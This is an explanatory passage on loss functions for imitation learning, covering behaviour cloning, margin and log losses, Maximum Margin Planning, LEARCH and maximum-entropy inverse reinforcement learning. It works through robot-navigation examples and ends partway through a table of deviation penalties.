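# Loss functions for imitation learning that penalise deviation from expert behaviour

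## What an imitation loss measures

Imitation learning methods train a machine to do a task from examples of an expert doing it. The expert may be a person with a joystick, a hand-written controller or another trained program, and need not be perfect. In their survey of recent work, *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) warn that a suboptimal expert can pass its errors on to the learner. Training reduces a number called the loss, which is small when the learner's choices agree with the expert's and grows as they diverge. Losses vary in how they measure disagreement, so two learners trained with different losses on the same examples can behave differently.

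A delivery robot on a pavement approaches a parked bicycle. It can pass on the left, pass on the right, where the road is, or stop. The state is the information the robot has at that moment (the bicycle's position, the robot's speed and the distance to the kerb), and the action is what it does next. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The horizon, written H, is the number of steps in the task. A robot that chooses an action ten times a second on a five-minute trip has a horizon of 3,000.

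To teach it, an operator drives the robot along its route by remote control while a computer logs each state together with the action the operator chose. One such log is a demonstration. Behaviour cloning cuts the logs into separate state-action pairs and fits a policy to them by ordinary supervised learning, much as one would fit a classifier to labelled photographs. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, writes the quantity to reduce as a plain average over the M recorded pairs:

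average loss = (1/M) × the sum, over all pairs, of the loss on that pair

Gradient descent then reduces the average loss. The computer works out how the average would change if each adjustable number in the policy moved slightly, moves them all a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this on small random batches of pairs.

The log records only the action the operator took at each moment. If an operator would pass a bicycle on the left four times in five and on the right the fifth time, the entry for any one bicycle shows a single choice, such as left. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis contrast this with knowledge distillation, a related technique in which one network learns from the full set of probabilities that another network produces. The log also omits how much worse the rejected actions would have been. Stopping might have delayed the robot by ten seconds and passing on the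 right might have put it under a van, but the log records neither outcome.

### Four losses on one recorded action

Suppose the operator passed left, an action we call a*. The policy gives every action a score f, which is higher for actions it is more likely to take. At this stage of training, the scores are 2.0 for left, 1.5 for right and 0 for stop. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. The exponentials are 7.39, 4.48 and 1, which add up to 12.87, so the probabilities are 0.57 for passing left, 0.35 for passing right and 0.08 for stopping.

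Four losses are basic:

- 0-1 loss: 0 if the highest-scoring action is a*, otherwise 1.
- Squared loss: ‖a* − μ(s)‖², where μ(s) is the action the policy outputs in state s.
- Log loss: −ln π(a* | s), where π(a* | s) is the probability the policy gives to the expert's action.
- Hinge loss with margin m: max(0, m + f(b) − f(a*)), where b is the highest-scoring action other than a*.

Squared loss needs actions with a numerical distance between them, such as steering angles, which "pass left" and "stop" do not have. If the robot output an angle instead, and the operator steered 20 degrees left, outputs of 17 and 23 degrees left would both have a loss of 9, even if the first clipped the bicycle and the second gave it more room.

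The other three apply directly. With a margin of 1, the table gives them for the scores above and for three altered sets.

| Scores | Left | Right | Stop | Probability of left | 0-1 loss | Log loss | Hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.57 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.5 |
| Left and right exchanged | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0 | 0.35 | 1 | 1.05 | 1.5 |
| Right and stop exchanged | 2.0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.57 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.5 |
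| Left raised to 4 | 4.0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.91 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |

The 0-1 loss does not measure confidence. It is zero for the original scores, and would still be zero if the score for left were only a hundredth of a point higher than the score for right. It is also flat almost everywhere. A slight change to the scores usually does not change the loss, so gradient descent has no slope to follow. This is the practical reason for training on a different loss, even when the goal is to report the 0-1 loss.

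Log loss has a slope everywhere. On the original scores, it pushes the score of left up with strength 0.43 and the scores of right and stop down with strengths 0.35 and 0.08, which are their probabilities. However, log loss does not account for harm. Exchanging the scores of right and stop reduces the chance of swerving into the road from 35% to 8%, but the loss stays at 0.55 because it depends only on the probability of the expert's action.

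The hinge loss works on one rival action at a time. It pushes the score of left up and the score of right down with equal force, and does not change the score of stop, which is more than a point behind. LeCun (2006), in lecture slides, calls the rival "the most offending incorrect answer" and labels log loss a "soft hinge". With only two actions, if g is the expert's lead, the hinge loss is max(0, 1 − g) and the log loss is ln(1 + e^(−g)), which falls in a similar way but never reaches zero. At a lead of 3, the log loss is still about 0.05 and still pushes the scores apart, whereas the hinge loss stops doing so at a lead of 1.

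A hinge loss with a margin of 1 falls to zero once the expert's action outscores every alternative by at least 1, which leaves the policy's capacity free for cases that still incur a loss. Whether this is an advantage depends on how the robot uses the scores. If the expert passes left and the policy scores left at 1 and the two other actions at 0, the hinge loss is already zero, but the softmax probability of left is only 0.58. A robot that always takes the top-scoring action passes left every time, while one that samples from the softmax probabilities does something else 42% of the time.

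A fixed margin is as indifferent to harm as log loss is, as the exchanged scores show. The remedy is to let the margin vary with the alternative. Give each action a deviation penalty Δ, the number that says how bad it is to choose that action in place of the expert's, with Δ(a*) = 0. The structured-margin loss is then

max over all actions a of [Δ(a) + f(a)] − f(a*)

With a penalty of 3 for passing right and 0.5 for stopping, the original scores give a loss of 2.5. Swapping the scores of right and stop lowers it to 1, so this loss does reflect the improvement. It reaches zero only when left leads right by at least 3 points and stop by at least half a point. Tsochantaridis, Joachims and colleagues (2005), in *Large Margin Methods for Structured and Interdependent Output Variables*, proved that a loss of this form is never smaller than the penalty of the action the policy picks. If the policy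 picks right, for example, right's score is at least as high as left's, so the loss is at least Δ(right). Reducing the loss therefore lowers an upper bound on the penalty. The designer chose the penalties of 3 and 0.5, and nothing in the log confirms them.

### The loss, the cost and the disaster

Training reduces an imitation loss as a surrogate for the true cost of the policy's actions. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) distinguishes the two, writing C(s, a) for the true cost of taking action a in state s, which the learner may never observe. The goal is a low total of C over the H steps of a run in which the policy chooses the actions. The loss and the true cost can coincide if the aim is to predict what an expert will do, but they can differ if the aim is something else, such as delivering parcels.

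Suppose two robots each disagree with the operator at 2 bicycles in 100. Both have a 0-1 loss of 0.02, even if one stops when it could have passed, losing a few seconds, and the other swings into the road. A disagreement can also be harmless. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis note that some tasks call for the expert's precise trajectory, while in others a different path to the same result is entirely valid. Agreement is not always desirable either. Santana points out that human demonstrators overshoot turns, hesitate and move jerkily, and a policy that matches them perfectly will do the same.

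Average cost is still an incomplete measure, because a policy with a good average can cause rare disasters. If the robot drives into someone at one obstacle in 10,000, a fleet that meets 1,000 obstacles a day has about a 9.5% chance of at least one collision on any given day. If the demonstrations include one such obstacle among 10,000 recorded pairs, and the policy gives the operator's action there a probability of only 1%, that pair has a log loss of 4.6 and adds less than 0.0005 to the average training loss, which is too little to notice on the training curve. If the operator never met such an obstacle, the fault adds nothing to the loss.

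Averaging the loss also favours common situations. ALVINN, an early self-driving system at Carnegie Mellon University, was a small neural network that learned to steer a converted Chevrolet van from a human driver's steering. In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau worried that a long straight stretch would make the network forget how to take curves and always steer straight ahead, so he kept a stock of 200 road scenes. At each round he added 15 new scenes and discarded the ten with the lowest error and five more at random. He discarded some at random because the driver sometimes made mistakes, and scenes with wrong labels, which the network could not fit, would otherwise have piled up. A high loss on one pair may mean that the case is hard and worth more practice or that the demonstration is bad, and the loss alone does not show which.

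### Small errors and unfamiliar states

Behaviour cloning assumes, like ordinary supervised learning, that the cases met in use resemble those met in training. This is often roughly true for an image classifier, because its answer to one image does not affect which image comes next. But a robot's action helps determine its next state. Ross and Bagnell (2010) observe in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the learned policy influences the inputs on which it will later be tested.

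Suppose the robot passes the bicycle a little too wide and puts a wheel on the grass. The operator never drove on grass, so the log contains no similar state, and the policy's next action is close to a guess. A poor guess takes the robot further onto the grass and further from the states in the log. This is called compounding error. Small mistakes lead to unfamiliar states, where the policy makes more mistakes, and in the worst case the total grows faster than linearly with the horizon. The first mistake can happen even without bad training, and Santana lists noisy sensors, control delays and randomness in the environment among the causes.

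The training loss can stay low throughout because it is an average over states the expert visited. Ross and colleagues instead define the goal as a low average loss over the states the learned policy visits. That average is much harder to work with because the designer does not know in advance which states those are and has to run the policy to find out. The harm a mistake does also depends on the task. A single mistake does little harm if the expert could get back on course within a few steps, but more if recovery is impossible, as when a robot has tipped off the kerb.

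*ALVINN*, Pomerleau's first account of his driving network, presented in 1988, reports training on 1,200 simulated road images. Pomerleau had not yet trained the network on human driving, but he already recognised that a network learning from a live driver would need to see how to recover from mistakes as well as how to drive accurately. A good driver stays in the middle of the road and so never demonstrates recovery. Pomerleau later used software to create the missing examples. It shifted each camera image sideways, seven times to the left and seven to the right in steps of 0.25 metres, and corrected the steering direction for each shifted view. After about five minutes of watching a person drive, the network could steer the van at up to 20 miles per hour. The gain came from turning each of the driver's actions into fifteen training examples, not from a better measure of error.

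The 1988 paper also describes a failure that a step-by-step loss is poorly suited to detecting. At a fork in the road, the network might output two very different directions, one for each branch, and the steering tended to swing between them. Either direction could seem sensible when scored one step at a time, but the resulting path was one that no driver would take.

### From steering networks to structured margins

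ALVINN, a 1988 driving network, graded deviations roughly by size. It used 45 output units to represent turns of different curvature, from sharp left to sharp right. The training target was 1.00 at the correct turn, fell to 0.89, 0.61, 0.32 and 0.10 over the four units on either side, and was zero beyond them. An output centred one unit from the correct turn overlapped most of the target, so its loss was small. Outputs centred ten and twenty units away had about the same loss because neither overlapped the target. The target also had the same shape whether the road ran beside a lawn or a ditch, so the loss did not reflect how dangerous a deviation was.

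A fuller treatment came from classification. Crammer and Singer (2001), in *On the Algorithmic Implementation of Multiclass Kernel-based Vector Machines*, extended the idea of a margin to choices among many classes and treated every wrong class as equally wrong. This makes little sense when an answer has parts, because it can be partly right. Taskar, Guestrin and Koller (2003), in *Max-Margin Markov Networks*, worked on recognising handwritten words of about eight letters. They made the required margin grow with the number of wrong letters, so the correct word had to outscore a reading with one wrong letter by far less than a reading that was wrong throughout. Tsochantaridis and colleagues then allowed almost any penalty in place of the letter count. Their running example was the parse tree of a sentence, where a tree with one misplaced node is nearly right but a 0-1 loss would penalise it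 as much as a completely wrong tree. A robot's route is also an answer with parts, and Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, brought the structured margin to imitation learning by treating the expert's whole path as the correct answer and every other path as a competing one.

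## Writing a margin loss over whole plans

Many robots plan a whole path instead of picking actions one at a time. They keep a map in which every cell has a cost, and a planner (a search program such as A*) finds the path from start to goal with the lowest total cost. Engineers usually shape the robot's behaviour by setting these costs by hand. They raise the cost of grass or steep ground, watch the robot drive, and try again. Ratliff and colleagues argued that a designer often knows exactly which path the robot should take but struggles to write down costs that would produce it. Their 2006 method, Maximum Margin Planning, learns the costs from example paths.

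### From a constraint to a loss

Each cell has features, which are numbers describing it, such as its slope or whether it is paved. Adding up the features of the cells along a path y gives the path's feature totals f(y), and the path's cost is their weighted sum, w·f(y). (Here f stands for features, not for a score as before, and low costs are preferred where high scores were.) Training changes only the weights w. Because the weights are tied to kinds of ground rather than to particular places, costs learned on one map also apply to another.

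Write y* for the expert's path and Δ(y) for the deviation penalty of path y. The margin constraint is

w·f(y*) ≤ w·f(y) − Δ(y), for every path y

The expert's path must be cheaper than each alternative by at least that alternative's penalty.

As it stands, the constraint is too easy to satisfy in one way and too hard in another. If the expert's path is cheaper than all its rivals by even a tiny amount, multiplying every weight by a large number stretches that lead to any size, and the planner goes on choosing the same paths. The method therefore looks for small weights. On the other hand, no weights at all may satisfy the constraints if the expert is inconsistent or the features leave out something the expert noticed. Each demonstration i therefore has a slack variable ζᵢ, the amount by which it may break its constraints, and the objective charges for slack. Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell, in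 *Learning to Search* (2009), write the problem as

minimise (1/N) Σ ζᵢ + (λ/2)‖w‖²

subject to w·fᵢ(yᵢ*) ≤ w·fᵢ(y) − Δᵢ(y) + ζᵢ, for every demonstration i and every path y

where N is the number of demonstrations and λ sets how much small weights matter compared with small violations. This is a quadratic program, meaning a quadratic objective with linear constraints. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains the slack by comparison with an earlier method, apprenticeship learning, which has none. With a suboptimal expert, that method can return weights of zero, under which every path costs the same.

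Even a small map has an enormous number of paths, and each brings a constraint. But if the constraint holds for the path with the lowest value of w·f(y) − Δ(y), it holds for all the others. At the solution, each slack variable is also exactly as large as the worst violation, because any more would add to the objective for nothing. Substituting that violation for the slack removes the constraints:

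R(w) = (1/N) Σ [ w·fᵢ(yᵢ*) − min over y of {w·fᵢ(y) − Δᵢ(y)} ] + (λ/2)‖w‖²

The part in square brackets is the structured-margin loss, now in costs instead of scores and with a whole path as the answer.

### Planning on lowered costs

Only the minimum is hard to compute, and it is itself a planning problem. Suppose a path's penalty is the sum of penalties on its cells, for instance 0 for a cell on the expert's path and 1 for any other. The training program subtracts each cell's penalty from its cost and runs the ordinary planner on the altered map. The planner returns the path that violates its constraint by the most. This is called loss-augmented planning. During training, the expert's path has to cost less than the alternatives even after the penalties have lowered their costs. In use, the robot plans on the original costs, which favour the expert's path by a wider margin.

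The trick works only for penalties that can be split up by cell. A penalty for changing direction twice, for example, depends on the history of the path, so it can't be assigned to any one cell.

The objective R is convex, so it has no false minima, but it has corners where the planner switches from one path to another, and at a corner there is no gradient. A subgradient takes its place:

g = (1/N) Σ [ fᵢ(yᵢ*) − fᵢ(ŷᵢ) ] + λw

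where ŷᵢ is the path the planner found on the lowered costs. Each round of training plans a path for every demonstration, compares feature totals, and moves w a small step against g. Features that the expert's path has more of become cheaper, and features that the planner's path has more of become dearer. Because A* needs positive costs, the program then adjusts any weights that would push a cell's cost to zero or below.

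Ratliff and colleagues also found a compact version of the quadratic program, whose size grows only in proportion to the number of state-action pairs and examples. But solving it is at least as hard as solving a planning problem by linear programming, which is far slower than A* on a large map. The subgradient method needs only a fast planner, which most mobile robots already have.

### Three routes

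In the delivery robot example, each route has two features, its length on pavement and its length on road, both in hundreds of metres. The operator's route is 400 metres of pavement, so its features are (4, 0). One alternative follows the same pavement for 200 metres and then cuts the corner across 100 metres of road, giving (2, 1). Another goes 300 metres by road, giving (0, 3). The penalty is 1 for every hundred metres away from the operator's route, so the alternatives have penalties of 1 and 3. Training starts from weights of (1, 1) with a step size of 0.1 and no regulariser (λ = 0).

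| Weights | Cost of operator's route | Cost of cutting the corner | Cost of going by road | The same three costs, lowered by the penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4, 2, 0 | 4 |
| (0.6, 1.3) | 2.4 | 2.5 | 3.9 | 2.4, 1.5, 0.9 | 1.5 |
| (0.2, 1.6) | 0.8 | 2.0 | 4.8 | 0.8, 1.0, 1.8 | 0 |

At the start, the road route has the lowest total under the lowered costs, so the loss is 4 − 0 = 4. The difference in features is (4, 0) − (0, 3) = (4, −3), and subtracting 0.1 times this difference from the weights gives (0.6, 1.3).

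The operator's route now has the lowest cost, so a robot planning with these weights would take it. Training on the undiscounted costs would stop here, because the planner would return the operator's route and the difference in features would be zero. But the operator's route costs only 0.1 less than cutting the corner, where the penalty requires a margin of 1, and 1.5 less than the road, where it requires 3. On another street where the pavement route is 420 metres long and the alternatives are the same, the pavement route would cost 2.52, and the robot would cut the corner. Planning with the discounted costs still returns the road route, so the same update applies again and gives weights of (0.2, 1.6). The margins are then 1.2 and 4, so the loss is zero and the weights stop changing.

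The example also shows why the loss needs a regulariser to limit the size of the weights. Multiplying the second row's weights by ten gives costs of 24, 25 and 39. The leads become 1 and 15 and the loss is zero, but the robot behaves exactly as it did before and would still cut the corner on the longer street.

In a follow-up paper, *(Online) Subgradient Methods for Structured Prediction* (2007), Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich tested whether the margin helps on new data. They trained three versions of a handwritten-word recogniser on 600 examples and tested them on 5,500. One version had no margin, one a fixed margin, and one a margin that grew with the number of wrong letters. The growing margin gave noticeably lower error on the test words, and the version with no margin overfitted quickly.

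### Why the loss bounds the penalty

The upper bound that holds for single actions also holds for whole paths. Let p be the path the planner chooses on the undiscounted costs. Then

loss = w·f(y*) − min over y of {w·f(y) − Δ(y)} ≥ w·f(y*) − w·f(p) + Δ(p)

≥ Δ(p), because p is the cheapest path and so w·f(p) ≤ w·f(y*).

The first line holds because a minimum over all paths is no greater than the value for p. In the first row of the table, the two alternatives tie for the lowest cost, and the loss of 4 exceeds both of their penalties. In the second row, the robot's path has a penalty of 0 but the loss is 1.5, so the bound can be loose.

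This bound covers the whole path the learner would plan, including any long detour after an early wrong turn, whereas behaviour cloning's loss covers only the states the expert visited. However, the bound applies only to the maps used in training, and only if the robot can follow its plan. It doesn't hold if the robot slips or meets a wall that isn't on its map.

### Convergence and regret

Ratliff and colleagues proved that with a constant step size α of at most 1/λ, the weights approach the best ones at a linear rate, meaning the remaining error shrinks by a constant factor each round, but only to within a distance of √(αC²/λ). Here C is an upper limit on the length of the subgradients near the minimum. With a step size proportional to 1/t in round t, the weights reach the minimum itself, but more slowly. In either case, the objective can rise from one round to the next.

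Both results require λ > 0, because the regulariser makes the objective strongly convex (curving upwards everywhere). The three-route example has no regulariser, so neither result applies to it. The guarantee can also be weak in practice. With α = 0.1, λ = 0.01 and C = 5, which is the length of (4, −3), the guaranteed distance is about 16, many times the size of any weight in the table.

The regret result concerns a robot that meets n planning problems in turn. It plans a path for each, then sees the correct path and updates its weights. Suppose that the features in each state have length at most 1 and that some weights w* would have had zero loss on every problem. The total penalty of the robot's paths is then at most

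(1 + ln n)/λ + nλ‖w*‖²

With the best choice of λ, the bound becomes 2‖w*‖√(n(1 + ln n)), but making that choice requires knowing n and the length of w* in advance. (The 2006 paper omits the factor of 2, though it follows from the paper's preceding line.) If w* has length 5, the average penalty per problem is at most 2.4 after 100 problems and 0.32 after 10,000.

Perfect weights are a strong assumption, and the 2007 paper avoids it by adding the total loss of w* to the bound. The bound on average loss then no longer falls to zero with more training. If the best weights have an average loss of 1, the bound approaches 1. Ratliff and colleagues also gave a guarantee for new problems drawn independently from the same source as the training problems. This guarantee does not get worse as the number of decisions in each answer grows, which is useful when one answer is a path of several hundred cells.

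Their results for approximate planners are less complete. They showed that a planner that comes close to the best path yields an approximate subgradient, and that training tolerates approximate subgradients. However, they acknowledged that the subgradients from such a planner are not approximate in the sense that the training result requires.

### Learning to drive from overhead pictures

The 2006 experiments divided overhead images into square cells, with moves allowed to any of the eight neighbours. In one experiment, the features came from five colour classes in a satellite image, and each training run used a single example path. When that path followed a road, the planner used the learned costs to follow roads in a part of the map not used for training. When the example path stayed under trees, the planner hid the robot in the trees there too. In another experiment, the features came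 from a helicopter's laser scan. On ground not used for training, the planned paths often matched the desired ones, and where they did not, they still kept to roads and avoided buildings and grass.

Ratliff and colleagues then trained a classifier on the same laser data to predict which neighbouring cell the expert would enter next, using the same features plus the distance and direction to the goal. It was right 70 to 85% of the time, but its paths were poor. If errors were independent, a classifier that is right 85% of the time would get twenty moves in a row right less than 4% of the time. This calculation overstates the problem because many single errors are harmless, but the classifier's training did not require its moves to form a sensible route.

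This comparison changes two things at once, because the classifier had no planner. Another comparison used the same planner for both methods. A trainer who knew the planner well, and had already seen the cost maps that Maximum Margin Planning produced, labelled regions of the map as low, medium or high cost, and the program fitted costs to those labels. The resulting map looked right, but the paths were still clearly worse on unseen ground. So the planner alone does not explain the advantage, and fitting costs through the planner's choices seems to matter. However, the evidence is a handful of pictures and one graph of held-out loss from a single site.

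### LEARCH

A weighted sum of features can be too simple a cost function. In one test, the only features were blurred versions of a greyscale satellite photograph, and the best weighted sum gave all ground nearly the same cost, so the planner took the shortest path. Ratliff and colleagues developed a non-linear version, LEARCH (from "learning to search"), partly to fix this.

LEARCH sets the cost of a cell to e^s, where s is a function of the cell's features that starts at zero, so every cell initially costs 1. Each round subtracts the penalties and runs the planner, as before. LEARCH then labels every cell on the planner's path +1, to raise its cost, and every cell on the expert's path −1, to lower it. The labels cancel out for cells on both paths. LEARCH fits a standard regression model to the labels, such as a linear model, a decision tree or a small neural network, and adds a fraction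 of the fitted function to s. The exponential keeps every cost positive and turns each addition into a multiplication, so costs can soon differ by large factors. On the grey photograph, a version with linear regression learned the expert's behaviour within six rounds.

The theory is weaker for nonlinear costs, because the convergence and regret theorems cover only linear ones. For LEARCH, the 2009 paper proves that an exact step is in a descent direction, but in practice each step follows a regression model's approximation of that direction.

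No costs could reproduce some of the demonstrations used to train LEARCH. People drawing a path around an obstacle often leave more room than they need. If all the ground nearby has the same features, the shorter way round has a lower total cost whatever cost is assigned to that ground, and every round of training lowers the ground's cost further without closing the gap. In one example, a single such path lowered the cost of grass so far that the planner could no longer reproduce a second, reasonable demonstration. Slack does not prevent this, because it allows the constraint to be violated but the violating example still changes the weights. The remedy was to rescale the two paths' total costs before comparing them, so that a difference in length alone causes no update. A further change compared the planner's path with the lowest-cost path inside a narrow corridor around the drawn one, which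 smooths out a shaky hand but makes the objective non-convex. Both changes lowered the loss on validation paths, though the corridor helped only when it was not too wide.

The main trial was on Crusher, a six-wheeled off-road vehicle in a research programme funded by the US defence agency DARPA. An operator drew example paths on aerial or satellite images, and LEARCH turned the images into a cost map that Crusher used for long-range planning. For one site of about 60 square kilometres, engineers had already built a cost map by hand. On validation paths drawn by a team member not directly involved in the mapping, the average loss was 0.551 with the learned map and 0.675 with the hand-built one. Crusher later drove more than 600 kilometres with learned maps in official tests. On two courses, the team ran it with different maps and added up the cost of the ground it crossed, as estimated by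 its onboard sensors.

| Course and map | Distance (km) | Average speed (m/s) | Total cost | Highest cost met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, learned | 6.63 | 2.59 | 11,108 | 23.6 |
| First, hand-built | 6.49 | 2.38 | 14,385 | 264.5 |
| Second, learned | 6.01 | 2.32 | 17,942 | 100.2 |
| Second, hand-built | 5.81 | 2.23 | 21,220 | 517.9 |
| Second, no map | 6.19 | 1.65 | 26,693 | 224.9 |

With the learned maps, Crusher drove slightly further, but faster and over easier ground, and total cost fell by 23% and 15% on the two courses. The highest cost fell much more. On the second course, Crusher drove over worse ground with the hand-built map than with no map. The test covered only two courses, and the estimate of difficulty came from another hand-built cost system. But LEARCH had not trained on that system's output, so the result shows more than agreement with the training data.

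The method does not depend on maps. For a four-legged robot, the planner was a brute-force search through 961 possible places for the next footstep. After training on footsteps a person had chosen by remote control, it tended to select stable cracks in rocky ground.

### Matching features instead of beating rivals

Inverse reinforcement learning aims to recover the reward that an expert is pursuing, but many rewards fit any given behaviour. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. In 2004 Abbeel and Ng proposed looking for a policy whose average feature totals match the expert's. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, such a policy earns as much as the expert whatever the weights are, and nobody has to choose a penalty.

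Ratliff and colleagues objected that in real problems almost no optimal policy has exactly the expert's totals, because the expert is imperfect and is not working from the robot's map. The algorithm then has to choose at random among several policies at the start of each run. Many such mixtures of policies match the expert's totals, but they can behave very differently. For example, two routes round opposite sides of a park may have the same totals, even though the expert only ever used one. Maximum Margin Planning only tries to reproduce the expert's path and makes no claim about what the expert is maximising.

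Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed the ambiguity. Of all the distributions over paths that match the expert's totals, they chose the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that commits itself to nothing further. On a map without random outcomes, each path has the probability

P(y) = e^(−w·f(y)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Fitting w comes down to log loss on whole paths, and the gradient for one demonstration is f(y*) minus the average of f(y) over all paths, weighted by probability. Maximum Margin Planning has almost the same update, but with the features of a single discounted path in place of the average.

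In the three-route example, the starting weights give the operator's route a probability of 0.16, and the gradient of log loss is (2.5, −1.7), compared with (4, −3) for the margin loss. At the final weights of (0.2, 1.6), the margin loss is zero and the route's probability is 0.76. Minimising log loss, which ignores the penalties, would still raise that probability.

In the maximum-entropy paper, Ziebart and colleagues criticise margin planning because, they say, there is often no reward that makes the demonstrated path clearly better than every alternative. One of them, Bagnell, had also co-written the 2006 paper. They tested the methods on journeys by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, on a network of more than 300,000 road segments, and compared each model's predicted route with the driver's for 7,403 held-out trips. Predicting the fastest route matched 72.4% of the distance on average, margin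 planning 75.3% and maximum entropy 78.8%. The predicted route covered at least 90% of the driver's on 43.1%, 46.6% and 53.0% of trips respectively. Taxi drivers' choices vary for reasons absent from road data, so margin planning should do worst with experts like them.

### What became of the approach

The largest comparison is in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), which learned rewards for roads from about 110 million routes that users travelled. It describes margin planning as easier to scale, because each update needs only a route search, but less robust to noise, and notes that the field has moved towards probabilistic methods. It also introduces a compromise called RHIP, which uses a probabilistic policy for the first few steps away from the user's route and an ordinary search for the highest-reward path after that. With no probabilistic steps,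 RHIP becomes Maximum Margin Planning, with the margin included in the reward. The table shows the percentage of drives that each method reproduced exactly in nine test areas.

| Cost model | Margin planning (LEARCH) | Maximum entropy | RHIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 42.4 | 45.2 | 45.5 |
| A separate adjustment for every road segment | 48.5 | 49.2 | 49.3 |
| Neural network plus separate adjustments | 46.8 | 50.1 | 50.3 |

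Margin planning is behind in every row, and with linear costs it did no better than Google's hand-tuned penalties, which scored 42.7. But the cost model also matters, since giving each road segment its own adjustment gained margin planning about six points and left it less than one point behind maximum entropy. The best setting for RHIP used ten probabilistic steps and trained 70% faster than maximum entropy. Whichever loss trained the costs, a fast search for the best path then serves the routes. This separation of learning the costs from searching for a path dates from 2006 and is still used even where the margin loss has been replaced.

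Operations researchers arrived at a similar loss through inverse optimisation, which aims to find the costs that an expert, such as an experienced delivery driver, is implicitly minimising. Zattoni Scroccaro, Atasoy and Mohajerin Esfahani (2023), in *Learning in Inverse Optimization*, considered all the weights that would make the expert's decisions optimal and chose those furthest from the edge of the set, so that small errors in the data would be least likely to matter. When no weights fit the data, they relaxed this into a loss that in special cases equals the structured-margin loss. *Inverse Optimization for Routing Problems* (2023) extended it to learn the order in which Amazon's drivers prefer to visit city zones, and its score would have placed second against the 48 models in the final round of Amazon's routing competition.

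The loss has lasted longest in self-driving research, where planners usually score a limited set of candidate paths. *End-to-end Interpretable Neural Motion Planner* (2021) treats the human driver's path as the positive example and randomly sampled paths as negatives, rather than searching all possible paths for the worst violator. *Perceive, Predict, and Plan* (2020) and *QuAD* (2024) do much the same, with one margin for distance from the human path and another for collisions. Sampling makes the method practical with a large neural network, but the upper bound then covers only the sampled paths. If the car later chooses from a different set, the training loss does not bound the penalty of the path it picks.

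*Beyond Waypoint Regression* (Abouelazm, Polley and colleagues, October 2026) presents a planner that samples paths the car could physically drive. Its loss requires the human path to beat each one by a margin that grows with distance and jumps if the sampled path hits something or leaves the road. The planner keeps every cost between a fixed minimum and maximum, which also prevents it from satisfying the margin by inflating the weights. To make training steadier, the loss averages the several worst violations instead of using only the worst. This average can be smaller than the penalty of the path the planner prefers. For example, averaging one violation of 3 with two of 0 gives 1. The loss is therefore no longer an upper bound on that penalty, even within the sample.

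On recorded real-world drives, their planner had a lower collision rate than two recent systems, SparseDrive and Alpamayo, without further training on that data. It is hard to tell how much of this comes from the margin, because the planner also trains on two losses that pull its final path towards the human one, and it represents other traffic differently from the other two systems.

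## Setting the penalty for each deviation

A structured-margin loss needs a deviation penalty for every alternative to the expert's choice. Demonstrations do not supply these penalties, so the designer has to set them, and their values determine which alternatives training discourages.

Suppose a driver slows down for a junction. The policy scores slowing down at 5, stopping at 4.5 and speeding up at 3. Adding a penalty of 1 to each alternative brings stopping to 5.5 and speeding up to 4, so the loss is 5.5 − 5 = 0.5. The next update raises the score for slowing down and lowers the score for stopping. If the penalties are 0.2 for stopping and 4 for speeding up, the totals are 4.7 and 7, so the loss is 7 − 5 = 2. The update then lowers the score for speeding up instead of stopping.

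The policy slows down in either case, so the penalties affect only how far each alternative scores below slowing down. Suppose training moves the two scores involved by equal amounts until the loss is zero. The uniform penalty then produces scores of 5.25, 4.25 and 3, with speeding up 2.25 below slowing down. The unequal penalties produce 6, 4.5 and 2, which widens that gap to 4. The policy trained with unequal penalties is therefore less likely to speed up at a similar junction where the scores differ slightly.

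### From a constant to a distance

The simplest penalty is a constant for everything the expert did not do. It requires no knowledge of the task, and some methods that combine demonstrations with rewards use it as a margin between Q-values, which estimate the total future reward of each action. A constant is too coarse for whole paths, because a path that strays for one cell gets the same penalty as one that goes the wrong way from the start. Ratliff and colleagues warned that with such a penalty, their regret bound would be much weaker and would grow with the size of the map.

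The next option is to count the cells on a path that the expert did not visit, as in the three-route example. Ratliff and colleagues call the resulting map of penalties a loss field. When actions have random outcomes, the designer can instead count the states on the expert's route where the learner would act differently.

A plain count treats a near miss as a complete miss. People draw and drive imprecisely, so a path one cell to the side may be just as good. Ratliff and colleagues therefore usually smoothed the field, and for Crusher's maps they gave a cell at distance d from the expert's path the penalty

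1 − e^(−d²/σ²)

The penalty rises from 0 on the path towards 1 far away from it, and σ sets how quickly. The printed formula is missing a minus sign and would give negative penalties. With σ at two cells, the penalty is 0.22 at one cell from the path, 0.63 at two and 0.98 at four. The 2006 paper reports "somewhat better" performance from smoothing but gives no figures. The validation losses for Crusher's learned and hand-built maps are averages of this penalty, so they measure how closely the planned paths followed the drawn ones, not how safe the ground was.

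If the expert's choice is not a path on a map, the designer can base the penalty on the distance between actions, but must know which differences matter for the task. For the four-legged robot, the penalty was half the squared distance between the predicted and demonstrated footholds, divided by σ². For a robot hand, three settings controlled the grasp. Because the hand is symmetrical, very different settings can put the fingertips in almost the same places. Ratliff and colleagues therefore compared the positions of the fingertips instead of the settings, pairing the fingertips in whichever way gave the smallest total distance.

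### Marking known hazards

Suppose the expert's path runs for 20 cells along a pavement. One alternative runs beside it, one cell further from the road. A second follows the expert's path except for four cells, where it moves one cell over into the road. A third takes a different street, ten cells away.

| Penalty | Beside the path | Four cells in the road | Different street |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 |
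| Count of unvisited cells | 20 | 4 | 20 |
| Smoothed, σ = 2 cells | 4.4 | 0.9 | 20 |
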